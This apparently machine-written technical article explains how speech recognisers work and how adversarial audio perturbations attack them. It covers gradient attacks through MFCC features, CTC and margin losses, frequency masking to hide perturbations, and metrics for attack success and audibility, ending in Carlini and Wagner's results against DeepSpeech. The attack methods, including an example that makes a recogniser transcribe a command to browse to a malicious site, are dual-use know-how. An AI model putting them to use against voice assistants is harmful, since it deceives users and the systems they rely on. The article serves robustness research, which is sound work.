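# Adversarial perturbations and frequency masking against end-to-end speech recognition

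## How speech recognisers turn sound into text and what an attacker changes

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, also called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. Every voice assistant, dictation tool and automatic meeting transcript relies on one. Recognisers make mistakes when there is background noise or the speaker has an unfamiliar accent. An attacker can also cause mistakes deliberately by adding a small signal, called an adversarial perturbation, to a recording. This changes the transcript, sometimes to a sentence the attacker has chosen, while the recording sounds much the same to a listener.

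### From samples to features

A one-second recording of the word "lock", sampled at the usual rate of 16,000 times per second, is a list of 16,000 whole numbers. Each number is a measurement of the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. With 16 bits per number, the values range from −32,768 to 32,767. The list doesn't mark where the "l" ends and the "o" begins.

Most recognisers first cut this list into short overlapping frames. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, uses frames of 25 milliseconds and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Each frame therefore holds 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the previous one, so one second of sound gives about 100 frames. Each sample falls into two or three frames.

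Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, describe the usual next steps. A Fourier transform splits each frame into its frequencies and gives a complex number for each one. The number's magnitude is the strength of that frequency, and its angle is the phase, or the wave's position in its cycle. The usual features keep the strength and drop the phase. Mel filters then add up the energy in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how the ear spaces pitch, and a logarithm compresses the result. Whisper uses these values as its input, with 80 log-mel numbers per frame. Many older designs also apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the band energies as a sum of cosine curves, and keep only the components that carry most of the information, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

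Some recognisers skip these steps. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network built at Facebook that passes the raw waveform through seven layers of learned filters. Each output covers 25 milliseconds of sound, and a new one comes about every 20 milliseconds, which is similar to the timing of the steps it replaces.

### From features to text with CTC

Much of the early attack research targeted DeepSpeech, which began as a Baidu design described in *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014). Attackers mostly worked on a later open-source version from Mozilla. For every frame, the network outputs a probability for each letter, the space, the apostrophe and an extra symbol called the blank.

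Training such a network poses a problem, because a transcript does not show which frames belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this by counting every possibility. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn an alignment into text, merge repeated symbols and then delete the blanks. A word such as "hello" needs a blank between its two l's, or they would merge into one. The probability of a text C given the audio x is the sum over all alignments A that reduce to C:

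P(C | x) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | x)

Suppose the audio has two frames and the only symbols are "a" and the blank. In the first frame, P(a) = 0.6 and P(blank) = 0.4, and in the second, both are 0.5.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | a |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | (empty) |

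The text "a" has probability 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, 0.22. For the empty text, the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. Real recordings have too many alignments to list. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives a count of almost 10⁴⁰ for 100 frames and 50 letters. Dynamic programming computes the sum with little computation by merging partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text.

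Decoding is the separate step that turns the network's output into a transcript. Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the resulting sequence. It can miss the most likely text, because several alignments of one text may have a higher total probability than the single best alignment of another. Beam search keeps several partial texts and sums the probabilities of each one's alignments as it goes. A language model trained only on text can also influence which transcript is chosen. In an example from Hannun, Case and colleagues, the network's raw output is "what is the weather like in bostin right now", and the language model corrects the city to "boston". An attacker who wants an exact phrase therefore needs audio that still produces that phrase after decoding.

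### Encoder-decoder recognisers

CTC multiplies the frame probabilities, which assumes that, given the audio, the symbol in one frame has no influence on the symbol in the next. Hannun's example is a recording of someone saying "triple A", for which "AAA" is also a fair transcript. If the first letter is "A", the next should almost certainly be "A" and not "r", but CTC cannot model this dependence.

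An encoder-decoder model does. The encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder writes the text one token at a time (a token is a character or a piece of a word), each conditioned on the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = Π_i P(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), x)

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) describes an early recogniser of this type. At every step, an attention mechanism weights the encoder's vectors so the decoder draws mainly on the stretch of sound relevant to the next character. When the audio contained "triple a", the model's top candidates included both "triple a" and "aaa". Whisper has the same overall design but uses Transformer networks for both the encoder and the decoder. Its decoder starts from a few control tokens that set the language and the task, and Radford and colleagues describe it as "an audio-conditional language model".

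The decoder predicts each token partly from the earlier ones. During training it usually receives the correct earlier characters, but in use it receives its own output. Chan and colleagues point out that one mistake can therefore corrupt the predictions after it. An attacker who only wants errors may need to disturb just one early token, but an attacker who wants an exact sentence has to get the first tokens right before the rest can follow.

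Both designs are in wide use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 Transformer decoders, 26 CTC decoders, 12 large language models and 8 transducers among the open models on its public ranking as of March 2026, with hybrid models counted twice. Transducers extend CTC with a component that takes account of the letters already written. Whisper's encoder, or a version of it, appears in 25 of these entries, although Whisper itself no longer ranks near the top. CTC remains in use largely because it is fast. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* project (2025) fits wav2vec 2.0 encoders with either a CTC layer or a Transformer decoder, which allows the two to be compared. On African languages, *PazaBench* (2026) reports a character error rate of 0.11 at 128 times real-time speed for the largest CTC version, and 0.09 at 7.5 times for the largest basic decoder version.

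### Which recognisers are end-to-end

A classical recogniser combines separately built parts. An acoustic model, typically based on hidden Markov models, relates sound to phonemes (the distinct sound units of a language), a pronunciation dictionary relates phonemes to words, and a language model ranks possible word sequences. Kaldi and Sphinx, two open-source systems that appear often in attack research, work this way. An end-to-end recogniser uses one network to convert the audio or its spectrum to text.

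| Recogniser | Input to the network | Output | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech (Mozilla) | MFCCs | CTC | Yes |
| Lingvo (Google) | Log-mel features | Encoder-decoder | Yes |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Raw waveform | CTC | Yes |
| Whisper | Log-mel features | Encoder-decoder | Yes |
| Kaldi, Sphinx | MFCCs, typically | Hidden Markov models with a dictionary | No |

"End-to-end" is used more loosely than the table suggests. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, consider eight senses of the term and settle on an integrated model that allows joint training and avoids separately obtained knowledge sources. They accept log-mel features as input. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond L_p clipping*, reserve "fully end-to-end" for models that learn their own features from the waveform, so they class DeepSpeech as "traditional". By that definition,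 Whisper would be traditional too. A reader comparing attack papers should check which meaning applies, because a claim that an attack fails on "end-to-end" models may concern only those without an MFCC or Fourier stage.

### The perturbation and the gradient

The attacker leaves the recogniser alone and changes only the recording:

x′ = x + δ

Here x is the list of samples, and δ is a list of the same length whose values are small enough that x′ still sounds like x. Choosing δ is hard because random noise of the same loudness usually has little effect on the transcript.

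The method comes straight from training. To train a network, a computer works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. The audio stays fixed and the weights move. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Every sample then has its own number g_i, and for small changes

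L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_Nδ_N

Lowering a sample reduces the loss if g_i is positive, and raising it reduces the loss if g_i is negative. Changing one sample may have a negligible effect, but each second of audio contains 16,000 samples. As an invented example, if every g_i has a size of 0.0001 and each sample may move by 10 steps on its scale of 32,768, then moving one sample changes the loss by 0.001, and moving every sample in one second of audio in the right direction lowers it by 16. The approximation does not hold for such a large change, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

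In the two-frame example, an attacker might want the recogniser to write nothing. The loss for the empty text is −ln(0.4 × 0.5), and its derivative with respect to the first blank probability is −1/0.4 = −2.5. Raising that probability by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.025. The chain rule extends this derivative back through the network and the feature stage to the audio samples. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) did this with DeepSpeech, taking gradients through both the network and the MFCC computation. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) notes that the property that makes these models easy to train also exposes them to attack.

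End-to-end design makes the attacker's job easier but isn't required. The attack in *Imperio* (2019) works on a hybrid recogniser, which combines a neural network with hidden Markov models, and needs only for gradients to pass from the network's output back to its input. Beam search is more of an obstacle because it has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to lower the loss and then check whether the decoded text has changed.

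### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack must make the recogniser output a phrase the attacker chose, such as "open" in place of "lock", while an untargeted attack only has to cause errors. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines both with the size of the perturbation δ kept below a bound ε. A targeted attack minimises the loss L(f(x + δ), t) for the chosen text t, and an untargeted attack maximises L(f(x + δ), y) for the correct text y.

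Researchers disagree on whether untargeted attacks matter. Carlini and Wagner consider them usually uninteresting in audio because a misspelled word does little for an adversary. That reasoning is fair for someone who wants a voice assistant to unlock a door, but less convincing for someone who wants to keep a phone call out of a searchable surveillance archive, where a garbled transcript is enough. Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, chose untargeted attacks because such attacks can work without access to the recogniser's internals or repeated queries to it.

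Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither and can at most send in audio and look at the transcripts. The 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, and a no-box case, in which the attacker knows nothing about the system and has no access to it. Black-box attacks vary in how many queries they use, which matters because a commercial service may charge for each query or detect the traffic. Among the attacks that the survey places in this class, one used 10 queries and another 1,500.

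An attack's success also depends on how the audio reaches the recogniser. Over the line, the attacker submits a digital file and the recogniser receives every sample unchanged. Over the air, a loudspeaker plays the recording and a microphone picks it up, along with echoes, background noise and distortion from both devices. These can easily destroy a perturbation made of thousands of small, coordinated changes, so an attack that works over the line may not work over the air.

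An attacker without white-box access can also build the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and use it to attack another, the victim. The attack transfers if the altered recording also works on the victim. The two models may differ in architecture, weights and training data. Transfer often succeeds in image recognition even between quite dissimilar models, and many practical attacks on image recognisers rely on it. For speech, it matters a great deal whether success means that the victim outputs the attacker's exact phrase or only that it makes more errors than before.

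### Sounds that the ear does not register

An attacker can keep δ unnoticed by making it small or by using a louder sound to mask it. Wu and Rajan give the example of crickets on a quiet night, which are easy to hear until someone turns on the television. The crickets are as loud as before, but the louder sound makes them inaudible. This effect is called auditory masking, and it is usually called frequency masking when the two sounds occur together and are close in frequency. The television is the masker and the crickets are the maskee.

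Masking is strongest when the two sounds have nearly the same frequency, and it extends further upwards in frequency than downwards, particularly when the masking sound is loud. Listeners differ in how much a masked sound must be turned up before they can hear it again. MP3 compression relies on the same effect to store inaudible parts of a recording less precisely.

A microphone still records the crickets. Their energy is in the samples and the Fourier spectrum, and it can reach the features that the network receives. An attacker can therefore alter sound that is in the recording but that no listener heard.

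## How the success of an attack is measured

An attack has to change the transcript without a listener noticing. Researchers score these two requirements separately, and different measures can give very different figures for the same recording. In one paper, 100% success means every output matched a sentence the attacker chose, while in another, 90% means nine outputs in ten contained at least one wrong word.

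### Counting errors in a transcript

Most scores start from the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference text using as few edits as possible, then counts the edits:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Insertions can push the WER above 100%. For example, if the reference has two words and the recogniser outputs six wrong ones, it makes two substitutions and four insertions, which gives a WER of 300%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters.

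The reference can be the true text, which shows how much damage the attack did, or the attacker's target, which shows how close the attack came to its goal. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the output matched the target exactly, with no misspellings or extra characters. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, give partial credit:

targeted success = max(1 − WER to the target, 0)

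untargeted success = min(WER to the truth, 1)

The maximum and minimum keep both scores between 0 and 100%. Under the loosest criterion, which Wu and Rajan adopted from earlier work, any non-zero WER is a success.

Suppose a speaker says "turn off the kitchen light", the attacker wants it transcribed as "open the front door", and the recogniser outputs "turn on the kitchen light".

| Criterion | Calculation | Score |
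|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the target | The output is a different sentence | 0 |
| Word-level targeted success | WER to the target is 4/4, so max(1 − 1, 0) | 0 |
| Word-level untargeted success | WER to the truth is 1/5 | 20% |
| Any non-zero WER | One word is wrong | 100% |

The output and the target share only the word "the", and turning one into the other takes three substitutions and an insertion. Against the true text, the CER is even lower than the WER, because changing "off" to "on" takes two edits in a sentence of 26 characters, or 7.7%. None of these scores reflects meaning. The single wrong word here reverses the instruction, but a harmless spelling change would raise them just as much.

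An average word-level targeted success of 50% could mean that half the sentences matched the target perfectly or that every sentence was half right, and only the first would give an attacker working commands. Olivier and colleagues report transfer rates of up to 81%, which are averages of this kind. At the character level, even a useless attack can score above zero, because unrelated sentences share many letters. The same researchers found a character error rate of about 80–85% between two random sentences, so they treat only character-level scores above 20% as partial success.

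### Errors that happen without an attack

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Google's Lingvo recogniser on 1,000 clean recordings, and it transcribed 58.6% of the sentences exactly right. Counting any error against the true text as a successful attack would therefore give a 41.4% success rate on unmodified audio. Lingvo's word error rate (WER) on the same recordings was only 4.47%, but small error rates add up over a sentence. If each word independently had a 4.47% chance of being wrong, a 12-word sentence would be fully correct only 58% of the time.

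The simplest remedy is to report the clean WER next to the attacked one, or the difference between them. Another is to use the recogniser's own transcript of the clean file as the reference, which makes the baseline zero if the recogniser always gives the same output for the same file. Wu and Rajan do not make clear which reference they used. They describe WER as the difference between the transcripts of the original and altered audio, but their formula divides by the number of words in the "correct transcript".

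Even with a baseline of zero, an attack's success may have little to do with its design. A recogniser that was nearly undecided between two words may switch after any small change to the file. To control for this, researchers can add random noise with the same energy as the perturbation to the same recordings. If an attack changed 35% of transcripts and random noise changed 30% (invented figures), the choice of perturbation would account for only five percentage points. This control matters most when any error counts as success, and least when the transcript must exactly match the attacker's chosen sentence, because random noise will almost never produce that sentence.

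Noises of equal energy can differ in how audible they are. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a listening test in which 20 people rated speech with adversarial perturbations and speech with white noise of matching energy. The perturbed speech consistently sounded better, especially at higher perturbation strengths. White noise is a reasonable control for damage to the transcript, but an attack that sounds better than white noise may still be easy to hear. For an attack that alters only masked sound, a stricter control would confine the noise to the same masked frequencies.

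### Peak level, signal-to-noise ratio and amplitude bounds

Carlini and Wagner measured loudness by comparing the largest sample in the perturbation with the largest sample in the speech:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max|δ_i| / max|x_i|)

The perturbation's peak is measured in decibels relative to the speech's peak, so more negative values mean a quieter perturbation. In "Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text", Carlini and Wagner's first attack averaged −31 dB. Since 10^(−31/20) is 0.028, the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the speech's peak. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking, and acknowledge that the measure may not be perfect.

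The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares energy over the whole recording:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σ x_i² / Σ δ_i²)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech. At 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times the energy of the perturbation. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation's root-mean-square amplitude is 1/√1000 of the speech's, or about 3.2%.

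The two measures can give very different results, even though 2.8% and 3.2% are close, because the peaks of speech are far above its average level. In a hypothetical recording with a peak of 10,000 and a root-mean-square level of 1,000, a perturbation that moves every sample up or down by 282 has a relative peak level of −31 dB but an SNR of only 11 dB.

Many attacks also limit the amplitude of each sample of the perturbation, so that |δ_i| ≤ ε. Olivier and colleagues used a bound of 0.015, which gave an average SNR of 30 dB. The same bound gives a lower SNR on a quieter recording. For example, a bound of 100 quantization steps is 1% of the peak in speech that reaches 10,000 steps, but 10% in speech that reaches 1,000.

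An attack's success rate means little without one of these figures. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that take three kinds of input, also measured the damage to Whisper. Its most damaging attack raised WER by 0.972, close to one extra error for every word. The scale-invariant SNR, which ignores changes in overall volume, was −11.5 dB, so the distortion had about 14 times the energy of the speech. A second attack raised WER by nearly as much (0.959) at −1.8 dB, which *SoundBreak* presents as a favourable trade-off, although the distortion was still stronger than the speech.

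All three measures leave out much of what determines whether a person hears a sound. They ignore timing. A hiss that is inaudible under a loud vowel can be obvious in the pause after it, but a single ratio for the whole file doesn't distinguish the two moments. The measures also ignore frequency, so they don't account for masking. Peak level doesn't distinguish a single click from a continuous buzz of the same amplitude.

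SNR can also overstate how badly a recording has been degraded, because every sample-by-sample difference from the original counts as noise. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) points out that delaying a recording by a few milliseconds causes a very large sample-by-sample error with almost no loss of intelligibility.

### Automatic scores of speech quality

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) estimates how a listener would rate the altered recording. Engineers designed it for telephone networks and speech codecs. It aligns the recording in time with the original, compares the two and gives a score from −0.5 to 4.5.

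In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) showed how far the audibility of a perturbation can diverge from SNR. They made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 recordings as "open the door", first with only a limit on the perturbation's total energy and then with an added penalty for audible frequencies. Both versions succeeded on every recording.

| Attack | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
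| Energy limit only | 27.9 dB | 3.3 |
| With a penalty for audible frequencies | 24.1 dB | 4.0 |

The second perturbation had about 2.4 times as much energy relative to the speech, but a better quality score. The penalty made the optimiser put more energy into fewer frequencies, where the speech masked it, instead of spreading a little energy over the whole spectrum. A researcher who ranked these attacks by SNR would choose the one with the lower predicted quality.

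A perturbation can be audible even when the PESQ score is good. Wu and Rajan treat anything above 3.0 as "good". *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a PESQ of 3.0 for about four hours of attacked Polish speech at an SNR of 27 dB, and calls this "fair-to-good". The speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, a measure of intelligibility, so the words remained clear. The perturbation was a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible between words.

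Some newer studies report several measures. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports SNR, an intelligibility score and POLQA, the successor to PESQ. It also averages the WERs of five versions of Whisper on each output, so that the result depends less on any one recogniser.

### How well the scores match listeners

Vadillo and Santana (2020) test the usual loudness limits most directly, in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*. They attacked a network that recognises one-second spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". For each command they built universal perturbations, which are fixed signals meant to work on any recording of that command. Earlier papers had generally accepted relative peak levels below −32 dB. For nearly every command, over 90% of the altered clips met that limit, and the average was below −40 dB.

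Eighteen people then took an ABX test, in which the listener hears a clean clip and an altered one in either order, then hears one of them again and has to say which it was. A listener who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| High | 55.6% |

In quiet and medium clips, listeners nearly always detected perturbations that the conventional limit would have allowed. In loud clips they did no better than chance, but with 36 trials per level, the true rate could be from 38% to 72%. The words remained easy to understand, and listeners misidentified only 4 of the altered clips across the experiment.

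Vadillo and Santana traced the problem to the parts of each clip outside the spoken word. They measured average rather than peak level, separately for the word and the background. Within the word, the perturbation was almost always below −32 dB. In the background it was usually above that limit, and in about half the clips it was above −20 dB, or 10% of the background's amplitude. One clip on their page of sound samples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, scores −32 dB by the usual method and −7 dB by theirs.

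The journal version, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), used 36 listeners and again concluded that the conventional measures are unreliable. Both versions study universal perturbations, which need more distortion than perturbations made for a single recording. In their preliminary trials, the single-recording perturbations were imperceptible. The results therefore show that staying below the −32 dB limit does not guarantee an inaudible attack, but not that every attack below it is audible.

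Other studies have correlated automatic scores with listeners' ratings, where 1 or −1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), 30 volunteers compared 90 altered speech clips with the originals and rated how similar the speakers sounded. The clips contained random noise, environmental sounds, or changes of pitch and rhythm. Across all clips, the correlation with the ratings was 0.04 for an energy ratio equivalent to SNR, −0.41 for maximum amplitude, and 0.24 for NISQA, a neural network that predicts speech quality. On the noisy clips alone, NISQA reached 0.93. A score that works for one kind of alteration may be useless for comparing different kinds.

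A study of music found a similar result. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 200 listeners on 18,000 pairs of clips. SNR had a correlation of 0.18 with the ratings, and the best existing measure had a correlation of 0.35. The alterations to the clips included changes of speed and pitch, which SNR handles especially badly.

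PESQ did much better in *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026), which optimised recordings to mislead UTMOS, a neural network that predicts speech quality. Fourteen listeners rated 80 clips from 1 to 5, and PESQ had a correlation of 0.90 with their ratings of individual clips. UTMOS could give high scores to severely degraded speech, so it is risky to judge adversarial audio by a neural quality score. But the clips ranged from clean to badly degraded, and ranking those is easier than telling a barely audible hiss from silence. One group of attacked clips also had an average PESQ of 3.21, above the usual threshold for "good", but listeners gave it 3.11 out of 5, against 4.46 for the originals.

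Listening tests avoid these problems, but their results depend on what listeners are asked to do. Judging whether a single recording sounds noisy is close to a victim's experience, while comparing it with the original is a much stricter test. *Dompteur* (2021) used a MUSHRA test, in which people rate several versions of a recording against the original, including a deliberately noisier one. Vadillo and Santana note that this method suits recordings of intermediate quality better than those with very small impairments. Listening tests also need unaltered recordings as a baseline, since participants in Qin and colleagues' study reported noise in 19% of such recordings.

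### Detection by software

A program may detect a perturbation that no listener notices. WaveGuard, the detector that Wu and Rajan used, transforms a recording in a way that should preserve its words, for example by lowering the sampling rate and raising it again. It flags the recording as adversarial if the character error rate between the transcripts of the original and transformed versions exceeds a threshold.

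A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean recordings. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, so an attacker wants a result near 0.5. That result applies only to the detector tested. WaveGuard flags recordings whose transcripts change under processing, so it can miss an attack whose errors survive the processing, even if another method would detect it easily.

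## Carlini and Wagner's optimised perturbations against DeepSpeech

Before 2018, researchers could make a speech recogniser write a phrase of their choice by synthesising new audio that sounded like noise, but had little success doing so with small changes to an existing recording. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a CTC recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, the successor to Baidu's original DeepSpeech. When the target sounded like the recording, the output moved towards the target. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the output was wrong but not necessarily closer to the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" for speech than for vision systems. On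 images, the same method could make a network that labels street scenes output the outline of a cartoon character.

Their method worked better for untargeted attacks. WER changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth loss, also called Houdini. At the smallest perturbation they tried, this loss produced a WER 2.3 times as high as the CTC loss did. In an ABX test, about 100 listeners correctly distinguished altered clips from the originals only 53.73% of the time, which is close to chance.

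Distant targets may have failed partly because the gradient of the loss was too small to follow. The gradient contains the factor e^(−d²/2), where d is the difference between the network's scores for the target and for its current output. This factor is close to 1 when the scores are close, but only about 0.000004 at d = 5. This is only a conjecture, since an attacker can rescale a small gradient, and Cisse and colleagues report the failure without testing its cause.

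About six months later, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed them as any sentence they chose, however different it sounded from the original speech. Their page of sound samples includes a recording that DeepSpeech transcribes as "without the dataset the article is useless" and an altered version that it transcribes as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

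### Setting up the optimisation

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation that produces the target text t:

minimise dB_x(δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and −M ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ M

Here C gives the decoded transcript, dB_x(δ) is the perturbation's peak level relative to the speech, and M = 2¹⁵ keeps every sample within the 16-bit range. Clipping enforces the range, but the condition on the transcript is harder to meet because gradient descent needs a measure of whether a small change has brought the audio closer to the goal. The transcript doesn't provide one, since it stays the same through most small changes and then changes abruptly to another text.

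The usual remedy is to drop the condition and add a loss ℓ to the quantity being minimised:

minimise dB_x(δ) + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

Ideally, ℓ is zero or less exactly when the transcript matches the target. The constant c sets how much loudness the optimiser trades for a lower loss. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on images rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but distorted the images more than necessary.

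For speech, Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss of the target text. A loss of zero means the target has probability 1, so the decoder must output it. The decoder can also output the target at a higher loss, as long as the target is more probable than every other text. In one attack they plotted, the transcript matched the target once the loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of e^(−10), or about 0.005%. Reducing the loss further adds distortion that the attack does not need.

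Minimising the peak level directly causes a different problem. The peak depends on a single sample, so a gradient step lowers that sample and ignores the rest. Another sample then becomes the peak, and the search tends to oscillate without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimised the total energy of the perturbation and used the peak level only as a limit:

minimise |δ|² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

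Carlini and Wagner started with a large limit τ on the perturbation's loudness. Whenever the optimiser found a perturbation that worked, they lowered τ and continued from there, until it could find no further solution. A later version of their code, which differs from the code behind the published results, checks the transcript every ten steps. After each success, it cuts the limit to 80% of its current value, or to 80% of the perturbation's peak if that is lower, a reduction of at least 1.9 dB. A factor closer to 1 would give a quieter result but take longer.

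For the published experiments, Carlini and Wagner ran up to 5,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on the whole recording at once. In a talk on the work, they said they also had to add random noise during the optimisation so that the perturbation would still work when saved to a 16-bit file. The optimiser treats samples as real numbers, but the file stores whole numbers, and rounding can undo a perturbation that barely works.

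### Taking gradients through the MFCC stage

DeepSpeech's network takes MFCCs as input, so its gradients normally stop at these features. An attacker who knew only how the features should change would still have to find a waveform that produces the changed features. Because the frames overlap, altering the samples for one frame also alters its neighbours.

Carlini and Wagner avoided this by rebuilding the feature calculation inside TensorFlow, the software that runs the network. TensorFlow can then apply the chain rule from the loss all the way back to the samples. Each operation in their released code has a simple derivative:

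| Step | Calculation | Derivative for the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasise high frequencies | u_i = x_i − 0.97x_(i−1) | 1 for x_i, −0.97 for x_(i−1) |
| Cut into frames and fade the edges | v_i = w_i u_i | w_i |
| Take the power at each frequency | p = (a² + b²)/512 | 2a/512 for a, 2b/512 for b |
| Add up power in mel bands | E = Σ m_k p_k | m_k |
| Take the logarithm | ln E | 1/E |
| Apply the cosine transform | Weighted sum of the logarithms | The weights |

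In the third row, a and b are the real and imaginary parts of the Fourier transform at one frequency. The remaining operations rescale the coefficients and replace the first with the logarithm of the frame's total energy. Frames are 512 samples long and start every 320 samples, so each sample falls in one or two frames, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients from those frames.

MFCCs discard phase, but the gradient still depends on it. The derivatives of the power at a given frequency, 2a and 2b, give the gradient the same phase as the wave already present there. The optimiser therefore raises the power by adding a wave in phase with the existing one, and lowers it by adding a wave of opposite phase.

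The logarithm also makes quiet bands easy to change. Adding 100 units of energy to a band that holds 1,000,000 changes its logarithm by 0.0001, but adding the same amount to a band that holds 1,000 changes it by 0.095. The |δ|² term in the objective penalises energy equally at every frequency and time, so the optimiser can add sound in quiet bands or pauses, where a listener may notice it more easily.

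Carlini and Wagner also tried a single large step with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every sample by the same amount in the direction that should lower the loss. The loss fell quickly, then levelled off well short of the target. The step could cause errors but not produce a chosen phrase. They attribute this to the strong non-linearity of the MFCC calculation and of the many steps in DeepSpeech's recurrent network. In their talk they said that most findings about images also hold for audio, but the method's success on images did not carry over.

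### A loss that stops once a character has won

The optimiser can keep lowering the CTC loss through changes that make no difference to the transcript. In an example from Carlini and Wagner, the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the optimiser can also lower the loss by raising the probability of the "A", which is already correct.

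They had solved a similar problem for images with a margin loss, which falls to zero as soon as the target class has the highest score. To use it on speech, they needed to know which symbol each frame should produce, so they ran the attack in two steps:

1. They generated an adversarial recording with the CTC loss and noted the most likely symbol in each frame. This sequence is an alignment π of the target text.
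2. They kept π fixed and restarted from that recording, this time minimising the perturbation's energy plus a margin loss for every frame.

Let z_i(s) be the network's score for symbol s in frame i. The margin loss for that frame is

L_i = max( max_(s ≠ π_i) z_i(s) − z_i(π_i), 0 )

and the full problem is to minimise |δ|² + Σ_i c_i L_i, again with a limit on the peak level. If "D" scores 2.0 and its strongest rival "X" scores 3.5, the loss is 1.5. Once "D" overtakes "X", the loss is zero and the optimiser can spend its effort on making the perturbation quieter. Carlini and Wagner printed the two scores in the opposite order, which would penalise the target symbol for winning. The form given here matches the behaviour they describe and the loss in their image attack.

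Each frame has its own constant c_i because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest character, which would make the rest of the perturbation louder than necessary.

The margin loss is reliable only with greedy decoding. Suppose an attacker wants an empty transcript from a two-frame recording, and each frame gives the blank a probability of 0.55 and "a" a probability of 0.45. The blank is more likely in both frames, so the margin loss is zero and a greedy decoder outputs nothing. But the empty transcript has a probability of only 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, while the three alignments that reduce to "a" add up to 0.70. A beam search that sums alignments would output "a". When Carlini and Wagner ran beam search on recordings made with the margin loss, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original, but they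 did not match the target perfectly.

### Results on DeepSpeech

The main test used the first 100 recordings in the test set of Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of short sentences read by volunteers. For each recording, Carlini and Wagner chose ten incorrect transcripts at random as targets, excluding any too long for the clip. The attack with the CTC loss made DeepSpeech output the exact target transcript for all 1,000 pairs of recording and target.

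| Goal | Loss | Mean peak level relative to the original | Equivalent share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different sentence | CTC | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| A different sentence, greedy decoding only | Margin | −38 dB | 1.3% |
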